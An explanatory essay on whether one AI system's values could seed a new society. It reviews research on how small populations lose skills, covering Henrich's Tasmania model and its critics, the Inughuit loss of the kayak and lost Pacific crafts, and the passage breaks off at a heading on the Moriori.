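# Can the Values Held by One AI System Restart a Civilization?

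## What would it mean to restart a civilization from one system's values?

Restarting a civilization means building a working society after the old one has collapsed, or building one where people have never lived. Most plans for doing so concern knowledge, such as how to grow food, work metal or treat disease. A few also rely on a machine to pass on a way of life. For example, a settlement might have three hundred children and no adults. An AI system runs the equipment that feeds them, teaches them to read, settles their quarrels and tells them what earlier people thought right and wrong. The children can learn about fairness, promises and the care of the weak only from that system or from one another. In twenty years they will be the adults, and the system will later stop working.

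The AI system in this case is a source system, the single system whose values a society starts from. Whether the children's society could work and last depends on what values are and how people come to hold them.

### Three situations

Discussions of a restart often conflate three situations: a system teaching the survivors of a collapse, a system raising a first generation in a remote settlement, and copies of a system forming a society among themselves. These differ in who learns and in what the learners already know.

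Most of the planning has been for survivors, though usually with books and disks rather than AI. The Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that encourages long-term thinking, describes proposals for a restart manual in the form of a book, stone tablets, an etched metal disk or a wiki. Kelvin Long (2018), a designer of starship concepts, proposed an artefact to help scattered communities begin again. He named the project the Apkallu Initiative, after the Sumerian sages who in legend brought people a moral code along with mathematics and agriculture. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes keeping the record on the Moon, but says recovery would still depend on whether settlers in space could support themselves. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, assessed shelters with a permanent staff trained to rebuild. Values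 rarely come up in these plans, though OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, suggests putting moral literature into libraries built to survive.

Survivors would bring a great deal of culture with them. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000, according to Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), and she expects them to live in bands of hundreds or thousands. They would speak languages, remember laws and have views on how to deal with theft. OscarD thinks convictions such as the wrongness of slavery would survive fairly well. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom OscarD quotes, expects the culture that followed to be less cooperative and less trusting. Both assume that some of the old culture would survive. A source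 system would therefore be one influence among many, and if a decent society followed, nobody could easily tell how much of it came from the system and how much from what survivors had passed on.

The AI system would matter more once the grandparents who remembered the old world had died. Long warns that all knowledge of that world might be gone by the third or fourth generation unless someone had written it down. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) allows roughly the same span for recovery. In its simulations, a collapsed civilization lies dormant for 20 to 100 years, depending on the scenario, before it grows again. These figures are consistent assumptions rather than measurements, and the model tracks technology and resources but not what people believe or care about.

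A remote settlement would have no grandparents from the start. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a "Founder" probe, a spacecraft whose AI builds a habitat from local materials and then raises the first colonists to adulthood "without adult-human support". Embryos are sent because a ship full of living adults would be far heavier and would have to keep them alive for the whole journey. *Android Noahs and embryo Arks* (Edwards, 2021) applies the idea to Earth. Spacecraft in orbit would hold frozen embryos through a mass extinction. Androids would later bring them to birth in artificial wombs, which did not exist when the paper was written, and resettle the planet. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Starship "Egg"*, a popular account of the idea, android nannies cuddle the children and computers educate them for 25 years, then help them form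 a government.

The machines raising the children would have to teach them values, because nobody else would be present to do it. In a reply to his critic, the philosopher Konrad Szocik, Edwards grants that such colonies could drift far from any religious or political norm, but says they would at least begin with "whatever values the android guardians are programmed with". He adds that the designers would have tested every part of the children's upbringing on Earth beforehand. But a full test would itself involve raising children without human parents, before anyone knew whether that was safe. Hein and Baxter are more cautious. They say a 2012 proposal was perhaps optimistic in supposing that androids with good language skills would make sufficient parents. They also ask whether it would be right to imprint children with, say, religious or libertarian values, and observe that parents and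 teachers in any ordinary society do something similar.

A society of copies has no children who need to acquire values, because every copy starts with the same ones. It is still unclear whether agents with identical values can agree on rules, divide work and hold one another to their agreements. Researchers can set up such a society on a computer and run it again if it fails, which nobody can do with three hundred children. Experimental evidence will therefore accumulate fastest for societies of copies, the case that least resembles the settlement.

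### Values, norms, practices and institutions

An amateur football league illustrates the differences between values, norms, practices and institutions. A player who thinks that winning by cheating is worthless holds a value, a lasting judgement about what matters that guides choices. When an opponent lies injured, players often kick the ball out of play, and after the restart the other side gives it back. No rule requires this. Players do it partly because they expect others to do it and know that others expect it of them, which makes it a norm. Football itself is a practice, an activity that people carry on together, with its own skills, standards of good play and ways of correcting mistakes, such as coaching and arguments after the match. The league is an institution, a lasting arrangement of roles and rules. It appoints referees, hears appeals and continues after all its current players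 have retired.

A source system could explain fair play to the children in an afternoon, but it could not establish the norm that way. The norm consists of what two teams expect of each other, and those expectations form only when the teams have played. The same is true of larger matters such as bribery. A child can learn from a story that taking bribes is wrong, but a court that refuses bribes needs judges, colleagues who would be shocked by a bribe, and litigants who do not bother to offer one.

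People acquire most of this by social learning, which means watching, copying or being taught by others. A girl learns to bake from her uncle, changes the proofing time, and teaches her own children the better version. Over many generations, such changes build into cumulative culture, a body of knowledge and skill beyond what one person could invent alone. People's dependence on it becomes clear when they lose access to it. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which over a hundred explorers were stranded in the Arctic and slowly died. They did not know the hunting techniques that the local Inuit had used to live there for millennia. Other expeditions perished in parts of Florida and Australia where local people found plenty to eat.

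These cases concern hunting and food, and values may behave differently. A hunter with a bad technique goes hungry within days and has reason to copy a neighbour. But a community that has become careless about promises may not feel the damage for a generation, and may not know which habit caused it.

### What "compressed" means

The society that a restart would replace consisted of what millions of people did and said every day. The restart would have to work from something far smaller, which might be a document that sets out principles or the weights of a model, the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model responds. In this sense the source system holds a compressed civilization. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) already has a modest version, a USB stick of language models that he keeps in case society needs a reboot. He compares the models to a "weird, condensed,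 faulty version of Wikipedia".

In *The Forever Book*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks for the smallest library from which a civilization could grow and go on to copy itself. Alexander Rose of the Long Now Foundation made one attempt in 2014, assembling about 3,000 books. When Kelly gave the task to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, it chose 200, and he judged the list among the best he had seen. He still concluded that no list of books would be enough. Most of the knowledge that industry relies on is tacit, meaning that its holders cannot fully put it into words. Companies that tried to set up chip factories from blueprints alone have failed because they had no experienced people on site.

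Kelly's acorn needs soil and a forest, and a whale embryo needs a mother, so neither contains everything required to produce the adult. If values resemble skills in this respect, some of what held the old society together came from people's surroundings, such as having neighbours who noticed what they did and elders who remembered it. That part was never in anyone's head or on any page, so it would also be lost.

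A model's weights probably preserve more of a civilization's values than a list of principles does. People write down "be honest", but they also write novels, letters and court reports in which honest people disagree about when a white lie is kind. A model trained on that material learns from thousands of applications of the principle as well as the principle itself. The material is still limited to what people wrote down, and they wrote most about what went wrong or seemed unusual. They wrote little about ordinary decency, such as leaving a neighbor's parcels alone.

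### Four tests

A restart could fail at several points, and a society that looked healthy after ten years might have failed already. Four tests separate the possibilities:

1. People acquire the values, well enough to apply them to cases that nobody taught them.
2. They act on the values when doing so costs them something.
3. They keep the values after handover, the point after which the new society must manage without the source system.
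4. They can revise the values when conditions change.

Children raised under the source system's supervision could follow its values without holding them. Suppose the settlement has a poor harvest, and a family with a full store shares its food. If the system controls the heating and has praised sharing since the family's members were small children, they may be sharing out of obedience. Sharing would be better evidence of their values if it left them hungry and the system would never detect it.

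Handover takes the longest to judge. Kelly does not count a library as self-reproducing until a copy made from its instructions has produced a copy of its own, and a similar standard makes sense for values. The children the system taught will remember it, but their grandchildren will have only what parents and neighbours passed on. By Long's estimate of how long memory lasts, a fair trial would therefore need sixty years or more. Handover never happens in James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear*, which Hein and Baxter discuss, because the robots that raise the first colonists of a distant planet are still looking after their descendants generations later.

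The same novel illustrates the need for revision. Robots gave the first children whatever they asked for, and as adults those children treat all goods as free. No one decided on this, because restricting supply had never occurred to anybody. It works while the machines keep producing, but in a shortage the colonists would have to invent rationing and some idea of a fair share from scratch.

Preserving values can conflict with revising them. A society that copied its founders perfectly would pass the third test and fail the fourth. At the extreme it would reach lock-in, in which one set of values persists so firmly that change becomes very unlikely. A society that forgot everything would change a great deal, but it would not have revised its values. Revising a value means changing it for reasons people can give, rather than losing it because no one remembers what it was for.

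The four tests also don't work equally well in all three situations. Survivors would pass the first test whatever the source system did, because they held values before it spoke to them. Copies of a system pass it simply because they are copies. Only for the children in the settlement are all four tests informative.

### Two answers

One answer to the main question is that values are information, which a machine can store and teach. Research on culture gives this answer some support. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others by social transmission. It describes language models as models of human culture, from which people already learn. Ordinary upbringing also makes the answer somewhat plausible. Children learn right and wrong mostly from a few parents, teachers and friends,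 and a patient machine trained on far more text than anyone could read might teach them as well as many of these people do. On this view, a restart would fail only if the values were badly stored or taught, and better engineering could fix that.

The definition supports this answer less than it seems to. Brinkmann and colleagues add that transmission often loses information, and that culture also evolves by selection, as people take up some traits and drop others. Selection requires a population with more than one way of doing things, and three hundred children with one teacher would begin with very little variation.

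The other answer is that values exist only where many people practise them together. On this view, a record of promising does not amount to a moral life. Szocik's objection to embryo colonies is close to this view. As Edwards reports it, Szocik wants living human witnesses who "link the generations and can tell the story", and thinks that without them the colonists would in effect be a new species. The paleoanthropologist Ian Tattersall is more pessimistic. According to Hein and Baxter, he predicted that infants growing up with no adults at all would develop pathologically and die out.

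Neither objection quite applies to the settlement. Szocik is concerned with whether the colonists would be continuous with humanity, but people could break with their ancestors and still treat one another well. Tattersall had in mind children with no carers, whereas the source system would talk to the settlement's children and look after them every day. Hein and Baxter also mention a case that complicates both answers. In Nicaragua in the 1970s, deaf children with no shared language came together and developed a sign language that nobody had taught them. These children had adults to feed and care for them, and they created a language rather than a morality. Still, the case suggests that a source system might not have to supply everything and might not control what the children made.

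The disagreement would affect how designers used a spare tonne on the spacecraft. Those who think values are information would add a larger archive and a second copy of the source system. Those who think values exist in shared practice would add embryos, and would have the children run their own games, kitchens and courts as early as possible, with the machine in the background.

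## Why can a small population lose skills it once had?

Adding embryos to the spacecraft would help only if the number of people in a society affects which skills it can keep. Anthropologists and archaeologists have argued about this for more than twenty years, mostly about tools. Much of the argument concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age, and whose people had much simpler equipment than the mainlanders when Europeans arrived. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that people copy one another imperfectly, and that in a small group too few copies turn out well to make up for the many that turn out badly. His explanation involves no catastrophe and no difference in intelligence.

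### How the model works

Suppose the people of an island fish with nets, and a net-maker's skill is measured by the number of fish her nets catch in a day. Every learner tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most end up worse than she is, because watching her tie knots reveals only part of what she knows. A few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.

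Henrich described these results with two numbers. Alpha (α) is the gap between the best net-maker's skill and the level her copiers most often reach. Beta (β) measures how widely the copiers' skill varies. He assumed that the copiers' skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Because of this tail, the copiers' average skill is 0.577β above their most common level, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant. The average copier therefore falls short of the best net-maker by α − 0.577β.

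That shortfall is the loss in each generation. The gain comes from copying the best person rather than an average one, and it depends on how many people there are to choose from. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people exceeds the average by about β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best of 800 net-makers would stand 6.7β above the average, and the best of 4,000 would stand 8.3β above it. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

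change = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If the result is negative, average skill falls even though every learner has copied the finest net-maker alive. Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners at which skill holds steady:

critical number = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose β is one fish and the island has two kinds of net. For plain nets α is seven fish, and for fine-meshed nets, which are harder to copy, it is eight. With 4,000 learners, both kinds improve. If the number of learners falls to 800, plain nets still improve by about a quarter of a fish per generation, but fine nets get worse by about three-quarters of a fish. A fine net that once caught 100 fish a day would catch 90 after about fourteen generations. The table gives the same calculation for other ratios of α to β.

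| Ratio α/β | Critical number of learners | Change per generation with 4,000 learners (in units of β) | Change per generation with 800 learners (in units of β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

The role of β means that differences among learners help. If they all make the same mistakes, nobody stumbles on an improvement for the next generation to copy. A source system that gave three hundred children identical lessons might reduce α, but it could also reduce β, and the critical number depends on the ratio between the two.

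However, the ratio of α to β does not determine how fast a skill decays. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, points out that two skills can have the same ratio even if people copy one far more accurately than the other. If α were 0.08 fish and β 0.01, the ratio would still be eight and 800 learners would still be too few, but the catch would shrink by less than a hundredth of a fish per generation. Very accurate teaching could therefore delay the loss of a skill in a small society for a long time, but not indefinitely.

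Alex Mesoudi, a researcher in cultural evolution, reproduced the model as a computer simulation in the tutorial *Model 9*. With a ratio of two, skill rose among 100 learners and fell with only one, and the formula puts the turning point between four and five learners. He notes that skill in the model unrealistically rises or falls for ever, and suggests making a skill harder to copy as it improves, which would make α grow over time. Henrich expected a decline to end when people settled on simpler techniques that a group of their size could maintain.

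### Who counts as a learner

N is the effective population, the number of people who learn from one another, which is smaller than a census count. Henrich started from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He reduced this to 1,000 because men and women did different work and children were not yet making tools, then to 800 by leaving out older people, who seldom take up new techniques.

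The effective population can also be larger than a village or band, because people learn from visitors, relatives and trading partners. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, describes the Khanty of Siberia, whose traditional sledges were not strong enough to be pulled by snowmobiles. One sledge-builder made a stronger version with features from Russian horse-drawn sledges, and the design spread between communities through relatives.

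The Tasmanians had no such neighbours. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off Australia's north coast, had little contact with their neighbours. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples that Henrich cites, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools. The peoples of Tierra del Fuego lived in a climate at least as harsh as Tasmania's, but they were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with groups to the north. They had bows, fishing nets and sewn-bark canoes. These comparisons fit the theory, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of numbers from other differences between the islands.

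The settlement's three hundred children would have nobody else to learn from after handover. Even if all of them learned to make nets, Henrich's formula implies that they could maintain only skills with a ratio below about 6.3, so their plain nets would slowly get worse.

### Whom do learners copy?

Henrich assumed that every learner finds and copies the most skilled person alive. This is unrealistic, but he chose it because it makes skills easier to keep. If skill decays among people who choose their teachers perfectly, it should decay sooner among people who choose badly. Vaesen accepted this reasoning for cases of loss. He also found that Henrich's result holds if skill follows a bell curve, although the population then has to shrink further to cause the same loss of skill.

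Vaesen was more critical of a 2009 model by Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas, which adapted Henrich's copying rule to explain why art, ornaments and finer tools appeared in the late Stone Age. In their model, a child first copies a parent and may later copy a more skilled adult, and is more likely to do so the greater that adult's advantage. Vaesen changed how the simulated learners chose this second teacher. When they chose at random, population size hardly mattered except in very small groups, and when they favoured typical performers, it did not matter at all. Even under the original rule, a population of 1,000 could sustain little more skill than a population of 250.

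That last result makes the settlement look less precarious. By Henrich's formula, growing from 300 learners to 1,200 would raise the highest ratio a population could sustain from 6.3 to 7.7. In the Powell model, the same growth would add almost nothing, because a population of 300 already gets most of the benefit.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) extended the criticism to Henrich in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill when learners copied only a parent or only the most common behaviour. If everyone copied the majority, for example, 4,000 people would do no better than 800. Henrich generously assumed that people choose their teachers well. People who choose badly would also lose skills, but a fall in numbers need not be the reason.

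Henrich had already allowed for learning from parents in 2004. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in average skill per generation is p times the earlier expression. Skill changes more slowly, but the critical population size stays the same unless p is zero. In the equation, copying a parent causes no average loss of skill, which is a generous assumption.

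The disagreement then centered on how people in small societies learn. Vaesen and colleagues cite field studies in which people learn mostly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues reply that interviews often capture only the first stage of learning. In one study of the Aka, foragers in central Africa, people said they had learned most skills from a parent of the same sex. The study also reports that boys learned to hunt elephants from great hunters, and the Aka had recently adopted the crossbow, which cannot have reached them through their parents alone.

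Another of their examples is food taboos, which are closer to values than hunting is. The anthropologist Robert Aunger compared the taboos of parents and their adult children in the Congo Basin. The children's taboos did not match their parents', although people there generally say such things come from parents. The children had learned from their parents in adolescence, but people outside the family influenced them to change their views after about age 20.

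This evidence makes it unlikely that anyone learns only from parents, but it does not show that people learn taboos from others outside the family because those others are better at them. A learner can see whose net catches more fish, but it is less clear what would make one person's taboo more successful than another's. In laboratory studies that Henrich and colleagues cite, people tended to copy whoever earned most when one option clearly paid better. When the aim was to match everyone else's choice, they copied the majority more often.

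Many norms resemble the second kind of task. A newcomer to the football league who wants to know whether to return the ball after an injury looks at what most players do, and has no reason to look for the player who does it best. This kind of copying removed the effect of population size in Vaesen's simulations. A small settlement could therefore have trouble making nets as good as its best ones, but much less trouble keeping its rules of play, provided that most people already followed them.

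### From a worse net to no net

A community can become less skilled at a technique without giving it up. Vaesen and colleagues imagine fishers whose nets bring in 90 fish a day instead of 100 after disease has killed some of the community. Henrich's account requires them to switch at some point to something easier, such as a hand line. But there are fewer people to feed, so they might carry on with the poorer nets. They might also eat more of something else, store food or trade for it. Learners could also make up for the shortage of gifted teachers by practising more, since skill depends heavily on practice.

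Henrich and colleagues answer that some skills fail all at once. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no bows at all, and what they know about arrows becomes useless. A gradual loss of knowledge can therefore make a technique disappear suddenly if it depends on a part like the bowstring. For techniques without such a part, the fishers' options seem realistic, and a society might live with mediocre nets for centuries.

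*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) models skills whose parts depend on one another. Each skill is a string of steps, and a person can do each step in one of two ways. How much a step contributes depends on how the person does certain other steps. In making a stone tool, for example, the right way to strike depends on how the maker has positioned the stone. Learners copy the whole string, with a small chance of error at each step. The study generated 6,000 such skills and compared how populations of different sizes performed over 100 generations.

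When few steps in a skill depended on others, groups of 500 people did better than groups of 10. This advantage disappeared as the links between steps multiplied. For a skill with 50 steps, each depending on 30 others, even groups of 10,000 did no better than groups of 10. One reason is that a single wrong step upset many others, and with a one per cent chance of error at each of the 50 steps, a learner had a 39.5 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. The other reason is that the best performers no longer stood out enough for learners to favour them. When everyone could identify and copy the single best person, population size mattered again, except where errors were very common.

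In their reply, Henrich and colleagues say that the errors in much of this study were so large that learners ended up with essentially random skills. At lower error rates, they note, larger populations kept an advantage until almost every step depended on almost every other. The two sides disagree less here than their tone suggests. Population size matters most when copying is neither so inaccurate that extra people cannot help nor so accurate that a small group loses very little.

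Some social institutions could be especially hard to pass on. A court that refuses bribes, for example, works only while everyone involved does their part. A larger population would not preserve such an institution if each generation got one part of it badly wrong.

### Losing practices by accident

A small group can also lose a practice because the few people who know it die or never teach it. Henrich gives the example of ten adults, eight who make barbed spears and two who make plain ones. In the next generation of 20 people, one would expect 16 to make barbed spears, but by chance only eight might. A few generations of such losses in a row could eliminate barbed spears even if they were the better weapon.

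Biologists call this kind of chance loss drift when it happens to genes. Henrich doubted that drift could explain the loss of skills in Tasmania, because accidents should affect easy and difficult skills alike, and people can reinvent skills lost by accident. In his own model, someone may work out how to make a fine net again, but with too few learners the technique decays again.

One advantage of drift as an explanation is that it does not assume learners copy the most skilled person. In 2011 work summarised by Henrich and colleagues, Laurent Lehmann and colleagues modelled the number of separate practices in a population rather than the quality of one. Larger populations held more practices, even when learners copied at random or only from their parents. The main objection to Henrich's model therefore does not apply to this version of the population effect.

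In *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution*, Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025) tracked the number of practices known in a simulated population, which had 100 people in their main simulation. Each person invents a new practice once every ten lifetimes on average, and about 1.3 times per lifetime learns everything that a randomly chosen person knows. When someone dies, a newborn who knows nothing replaces them. The number of practices repeatedly climbed for many generations and then suddenly fell almost to zero, although the population stayed at 100. They calculated that such a collapse happens about once every 85 generations on average.

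The collapses occur because knowledge is unevenly spread. At most times, about 23 of the 100 people know nearly everything the population has accumulated, and the others know very little. If by chance enough of the 23 die before others have learned from them, the population loses all its accumulated knowledge. How often people learn matters as much as how many people there are. When people learned from others less than once per lifetime on average, little knowledge accumulated.

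The assumption that learners absorb everything a teacher knows at once is unrealistic, and it makes the collapses more abrupt. Wakano and colleagues also ran a version in which each practice had its own chance of passing to the learner. The number of practices then rose and fell less regularly, but it still collapsed whenever all the lines of teachers and learners from earlier generations died out. They compare this to traditional crafts that pass from master to apprentice as a bundle and vanish if the masters die without successors.

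85 generations is a very long time for a settlement, and population growth would make such an accident less likely. The more useful lesson may be that a society that seems to have enough healers or judges could depend on a few people who all learned from the same teacher, and counting them would not reveal this.

### Do larger societies have more complex tools?

If the theory is right, larger populations should usually have more complex tools. Researchers have tested this by counting the kinds of tools a people uses and the parts in each tool. A fair test also has to allow for other explanations, because people who face a high risk of going hungry may need more specialised equipment, and people who often move camp may carry less.

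Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one such alternative, and only two supported the theory. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger populations had more complex toolkits among 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania, and Mark Collard and colleagues found the same among 45 small-scale food-producing groups from several continents. The other six found no effect of population size. In four of them, tools varied only with measures of environmental risk, and in another, with both risk and mobility.

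Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that the two positive results support Henrich's explanation. Larger societies tend to have more specialists, and a full-time blacksmith can master techniques that a part-time one cannot. If specialisation explains the results, the complex tools would come from extra practice. Specialisation even works against Henrich's mechanism, because it reduces the number of people who learn each skill.

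Henrich and colleagues reject the tally because, they say, three of the six negative studies used the same or very similar data and another contained no test. That would leave three separate negative results against two positive ones. They also cite work that Vaesen and colleagues left out, including studies that link population size to features of languages and to rates of innovation in cities.

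Their main objection is that the negative studies relied on headcounts. If groups traded, intermarried and visited one another, a band of 200 might have been learning from thousands. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since anyone can attribute a negative result to unmeasured contact. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, from an earlier round of the same dispute, argues that models of this kind plainly contradict what is known about hunter-gatherers. Comparisons across societies will not settle the matter until researchers measure who learned from whom.

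### Experiments with groups

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the number of people and control whom they learn from. Henrich and colleagues review experiments with tasks such as tying knots, solving jigsaw puzzles and building virtual totem poles. In some, each person learns from those who came before, and in others a fixed group repeats the task. They report that larger groups produced better results in several independent studies.

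In the experiment closest to the Tasmanian case, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) showed groups how to make a simple tool that earned little and a complex tool that earned more but was easier to get wrong. Small groups were much more likely than larger ones to fall back on the simple tool and lose the ability to make the complex one, even though all their members had seen it made at the start.

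Caldwell and Millen (2010) found no connection between group size and skill. Henrich and colleagues think the task was probably too easy. This would fit the formula, since at a ratio of two, five learners are already enough to prevent any loss, so adding more would not help. But they offered this explanation after the result was known. A stronger test would first estimate α and β for a task and then predict the group size at which performance should start to fall.

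These experiments answer one criticism of the model, because group size still made a difference even though participants could choose whom to copy and often did not choose the best performer. However, the experimenters told participants how well each member of the group had done. People in a real community don't get such scores, especially for qualities such as fairness or patience, where the person with the best reputation may only be the best at appearing good.

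Outside the laboratory, the anthropologist Adrian Bell studied women in Tonga who were learning a weaving technique that was new to them. Their results followed the lopsided curve Henrich had assumed. Bell's estimates of α and β suggested the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. The technique had already disappeared from Tonga once, after European contact, and its reconstruction began with a tattered museum specimen.

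### Why there is no minimum number

Population size matters most when learners lose some but not nearly all of a skill in copying it, when their results differ, and when they can both recognise the better performers and spend time with them. It also matters for any practice that only a few people know, however they learned it. These conditions fit difficult crafts well, but they fit widely shared norms less well because a child meets such norms everywhere and copies what most people do.

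Even for crafts, a planner cannot use the formula to decide how many settlers to send, because a small error in the ratio greatly changes the critical number. That number is 616 learners at a ratio of seven and 4,550 at a ratio of nine, and hardly anyone has measured α and β for a real skill. The ratio also differs from skill to skill, and better teaching or more practice can change it.

How people divide their work also matters. Three hundred settlers who all learned every trade could sustain ratios up to 6.3. If they split into ten trades of 30 people each, the limit for each trade would fall to about four. But each specialist would practise far more, which should make copying more accurate, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

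A population too small to maintain a skill can recover it by growing. If the settlement started with 300 net-makers and doubled that number every generation, average skill at making plain nets, which have a ratio of seven, would decline for two generations and then recover. By the fourth generation, it would be higher than at the start. A settlement that stayed at 600 net-makers would keep losing the skill, though very slowly.

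## Which practices have been lost, and did moral practices go with them?

Henrich's model describes how a small population could lose its skills. Archaeologists and historians have only a handful of cases for testing whether any population lost them that way, and most involve boats, tools and fishing. Very few involve values. In one, a people of fewer than two thousand kept a ban on killing for centuries, even when many of them died as a result.

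### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and the sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. They were making bone tools by 18,000 years ago. Henrich reports that archaeologists at Rocky Cape, in the north-west, found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits about 7,000 years old. In deposits about 4,000 years old the ratio was fifteen to one, and after about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Europeans who later described Tasmanian equipment in detail never mentioned bone tools, so the technique seems not to have returned.

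Henrich adds nets, boomerangs and warm clothing to the things the Tasmanians lost or never developed. *The empirical case against the "demographic turn" in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) accepts only bone points as a definite loss. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians went on making bark canoes and woven baskets, which take much more skill. In Henrich's model the hardest techniques should be lost first, so a shortage of learners does not explain why people kept the canoe and gave up the bone point.

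Tasmanians probably used some of their bone points to make warm clothing, and Henrich thinks the tools and the clothing may have disappeared together. Europeans found Tasmanians wearing loose wallaby skins and greasing their bare skin, while their neighbours across the strait had snug possum-skin cloaks. Collard and colleagues suggest that conditions changed and people no longer needed the points. The dates don't fit a simple version of this explanation, in which milder weather made the points unnecessary, because people kept making them for thousands of years after the ice age ended.

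Whether Tasmanians gave up fishing is more doubtful. Fish bones are common in deposits from 8,000 to 5,000 years ago, and Henrich cites an estimate that fish supplied about a fifth of the meat people ate. The bones then become rarer, and none are younger than about 3,800 years. But in 2002 an archaeologist named Bassett argued that the fish had been in the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear in the later deposits, after fish bones disappear. Collard and colleagues cite historical records of some Tasmanians eating fish. They add that people with plenty of seals and shellfish may have had little reason to fish. The first farmers in Britain ate no seafood, even near the coast, while their population was growing fast.

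Many early visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish and refused it when offered, though they readily accepted other gifts. This disgust is closer to a value than to a skill. Nobody can tell from the bones whether it ended fishing or developed once nobody remembered fish as food.

Some descriptions of these changes have caused lasting offence. Rhys Jones, the archaeologist who excavated Rocky Cape, asked in 1977 whether isolation had condemned the Tasmanians to "a slow strangulation of the mind". Colonists had long called them primitive to excuse taking their land, and declared them extinct in 1876, although thousands of Tasmanian Aboriginal people live on the island today. The comparison with the mainland was also unfair. Henrich compared about 24 Tasmanian tools with "hundreds" on the mainland. Collard and colleagues trace the mainland figure to a guess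 by Jones that combined the tools of several peoples. In comparable counts of food-getting tools, the Tasmanians had 11 and four other Aboriginal peoples had between 11 and 16. Such counts also leave out law, song and knowledge of the land.

### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-west Greenland are a clearer case of loss. When the British explorer John Ross met them in 1818, they had no kayaks and did not know how to build any. His interpreter learned that the people who knew how had died many years earlier (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues, 2018, *Living in an oasis*). Later explorers noted that the Inughuit also lacked bows and leisters, which are pronged fish spears. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the char that filled their streams. The Inughuit later recovered lost practices, and someone who took part described the recovery to an ethnographer.

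Disease probably ended kayak-building, although the usual date is wrong. According to a well-known passage in *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011), reproduced in *A paragraph I am thinking about* (Hugh-Jones, 2016), an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older, knowledgeable people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. But Ross found no kayaks in 1818, so the deaths that ended kayak-building must have come earlier, though perhaps not much earlier. *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (Walls, Knudsen and Larsen, 2015) redated a kayak from the region and concluded that local people had used such boats until shortly before the colonial period. Kayak-building therefore seems to have ended because a few experts died suddenly, rather than through the slow decay that Henrich's model describes.

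Wood may also have been scarce. Ross's interpreter was surprised to see sledges made entirely of bone and antler. A shortage would have made boats hard to replace even if people still knew how to build them.

The kayak returned in the early 1860s with migrants from Baffin Island. *Merqusâq*, Mary-Rousselière's short life of one of them, describes families who had fled a blood feud and followed a shaman named Qitlaq northward for years. More than forty set out, but many turned back, and *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) puts the number who arrived at about 16. One of the migrants told the ethnographer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that his people had taught the Inughuit to build kayaks, shoot with bows, spear salmon and add long entrance tunnels to their snow houses. The migrants in turn adopted the Inughuit sledge, which was better than their own.

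Most of the migrants left after about six years. By then, a group of about 16 had restored skills that more than a hundred people had lacked for over forty years. The Inughuit were already expert hunters of seals and walrus and had kept most of their way of life, so they needed only the missing parts. Their population grew from 100–140 to 220–250 within a generation, which Jeppesen and colleagues attribute to the immigration.

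If Boyd and colleagues describe the burial custom accurately, a norm survived the epidemic and made the loss worse. People kept their duty to the dead by burying kayaks and bows that a learner might have copied.

### Canoes and pottery in the Pacific

W. H. R. Rivers, a British physician and anthropologist, collected similar cases in his essay *The Disappearance of Useful Arts* (1912). In the Torres Islands, now part of Vanuatu, people had no canoes and went to sea on bamboo rafts, although their ancestors must have arrived in something better. On other islands, people no longer made pottery, but fragments of old pots remained. Archaeologists have since found that people in Samoa and Tonga gave up pottery roughly two thousand years ago and did not take it up again before Europeans came.

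Rivers doubted that islanders gave up canoes because they no longer needed them. On many islands only certain men built canoes, so an epidemic or a war could kill every builder. He also thought religion mattered, because a new canoe required rites to make it safe. If the men who knew the rites died, others might not feel entitled to build a canoe, even if they could carve a hull. Rivers had no dates for most of these losses and no way to test his explanations. Still, the second explanation applies to other practices too. A community could lose its court if everyone it recognised as a judge died, even if others knew the law well.

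### The Moriori and the law against killing

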